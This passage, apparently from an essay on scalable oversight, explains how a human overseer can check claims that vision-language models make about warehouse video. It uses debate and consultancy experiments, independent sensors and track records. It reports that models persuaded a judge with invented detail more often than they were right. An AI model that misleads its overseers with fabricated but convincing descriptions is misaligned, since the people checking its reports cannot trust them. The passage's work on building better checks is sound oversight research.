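| After consultancy | 59.9% | 55.3% | 51.7% | 46.5% |
| After debate | 60.5% | 58.6% | 58.7% | 59.3% |

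The weaker models' large gains come partly from debating a stronger opponent. Always siding with Qwen in its disputes would have been right 55.0% of the time. Debate did 5.5 points better, but the judge was still wrong on about four in ten disputed questions.

Debate doesn't correct errors that both models make, because the models agree on those claims. Suppose two models each judge 80 of 100 yes-or-no claims correctly and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. They are both right about 72 claims, disagree about 16 and are both wrong about 12. A judge who settles 60% of the disagreements correctly brings the number of correct answers to about 82, and a perfect judge brings it to 88. The 12 shared errors remain, and they would look like the most reliable claims in the report because both models agree on them. The analyst should therefore also check a random sample of the claims on which the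 models agree.

The judge also had no verified evidence. In the original digit experiment, the liar could choose misleading pixels but not invent them. Here, the judge received only words, so a convincingly detailed description of an imaginary cat would give it much the same kind of material as a description of a real one. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model can mislead the judge with invented descriptions. They may have encouraged this by instructing the judge to treat detail as a sign of credibility. In consultancy, every model except Qwen convinced the judge more often than it was right.

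An overseer who can open a few crops can use debate to decide which ones to open. She asks both models to identify the exact place where their descriptions conflict, then cuts that crop from the original file herself and looks at it. If one model describes the roller door as open and the other describes it as closed, looking at a single crop is more useful than another round of argument.

### Sensors and records that fail differently

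Darkness, glare and frozen frames in the warehouse recording affect every model that processes it, but they may not affect another sensor. A participant in the study of varied descriptions pointed out that if models' descriptions differed on whether a bottle was square or round, he could tell by holding it.

| Source | Claim it could test | What it really records | Possible link to the camera or the model |
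|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone | Forklift passes after dark | Engine noise, including from off camera | Same power supply and clock as the camera |
| Depth sensor | The worker's distance | Distance to the nearest surface in each direction | The model's box may determine where she reads it |
| Door log | Forklift passes | Door openings by anyone | Clock set by the same recorder |
| Stock count | A missing box | Stock in the whole warehouse at one time | Software may calculate it from the order records |

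None of these measures exactly what the report claims. Forty door openings don't confirm forty passes, because people on foot also use the door. The analyst first has to work out what the other source would show if the claim were true and if it were false.

She can test a source's independence in four ways:

1. **Trace its origin.** If software calculates the stock by subtracting orders, an unrecorded removal won't appear in the figure. Someone has to count the boxes on the shelf.
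2. **Look for a shared cause of failure.** A power cut could stop the camera and the door log together. If one wrong clock sets both timestamps, their agreement doesn't confirm the time.
3. **Keep the results apart.** A model that receives sound and picture together may report hearing a forklift because it saw one. It should get the sound alone, and the person counting stock shouldn't know the expected number.
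4. **Compare mistakes on a checked sample.** If the microphone and the camera miss the same passes, they don't count as two witnesses.

The analyst could use the sound to test the false trend in forklift traffic, which arose because the model missed more passes in the dark. Darkness doesn't affect a microphone, so counting passes by sound might show that traffic hadn't fallen. But if a noisy fan runs only in the evening, the sound count would miss passes then too. The analyst should check a few evening clips before relying on it.

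A second source can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose the door log has entries for 34 of the 1,110 segments where the model found no pass. The analyst watches all 34 in 17 minutes and finds 26 passes, including the three from her earlier sample of 111 unflagged segments. The other 108 segments in that sample had no log entry and no pass, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 30 passes in the rest of the unflagged footage.

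With the 81 she estimated for the flagged segments, her new total is 107. The plausible range is roughly 90 to 140, compared with 83 to 166 before. Eight of the 34 log entries didn't correspond to a pass, but she could still use the log to decide where to look because it didn't tend to miss the same passes as the model. She could also use it as a second list for capture-recapture, as she did with the crates.

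Combining sources can also help with mirages. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study of heart-imaging models in which a system compared answers with and without the input and checked them against other kinds of data. They report that this cut the combined system's mirage rate to zero without reducing its diagnostic accuracy. Because the system used both checks, we can't tell from this result how much the other data contributed.

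### Accept, weaken, check or refuse

After every available check, the overseer may still have to accept part of a claim based on the model's track record, and this part is the residual trust. A track record is useful only if it comes from the same kind of claim and similar footage, because a model that reads labels well may still count objects badly. It should also come from randomly chosen claims, since the claims that are easiest to check are probably also the easiest to get right.

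Suppose the model was right about 95 of 100 such claims, so its error rate is probably between 2% and 11%. If acting on a wrong claim would waste eight hours of work, a 5% error rate would waste an average of 24 minutes per claim. A ten-minute check is worthwhile if it would catch more than about 40% of the errors. If a mistake would waste only an hour, the average loss is three minutes, and the overseer can reasonably accept the claim without the check.

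She can often weaken a claim instead, which loses nothing if the weaker version still answers the question. "At least 44 crates" is enough for a fire inspector who wants to know whether there are more than 40, but not for an insurer who needs the exact number.

Asking a sighted person makes sense when they could settle the claim quickly and a mistake would be serious. A blind person who isn't sure whether a medicine label reads 100 mg or 200 mg should ask someone who can see it, even if three models agree. The question should be "What does the label say?", because people may carelessly answer yes to "Does it say 100 mg?" For an underdetermined claim, a sighted person would only add another guess.

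The overseer should refuse a claim if no available check or record can settle it, no weaker version would be useful, and a mistake would do more harm than she can accept. Refusing a claim doesn't mean it is false. If a manager asks whether to dismiss the man with the box for theft, the analyst can report what the footage and order records show, but she should decline to say whether he meant to steal, even if every model she queries answers that he did.
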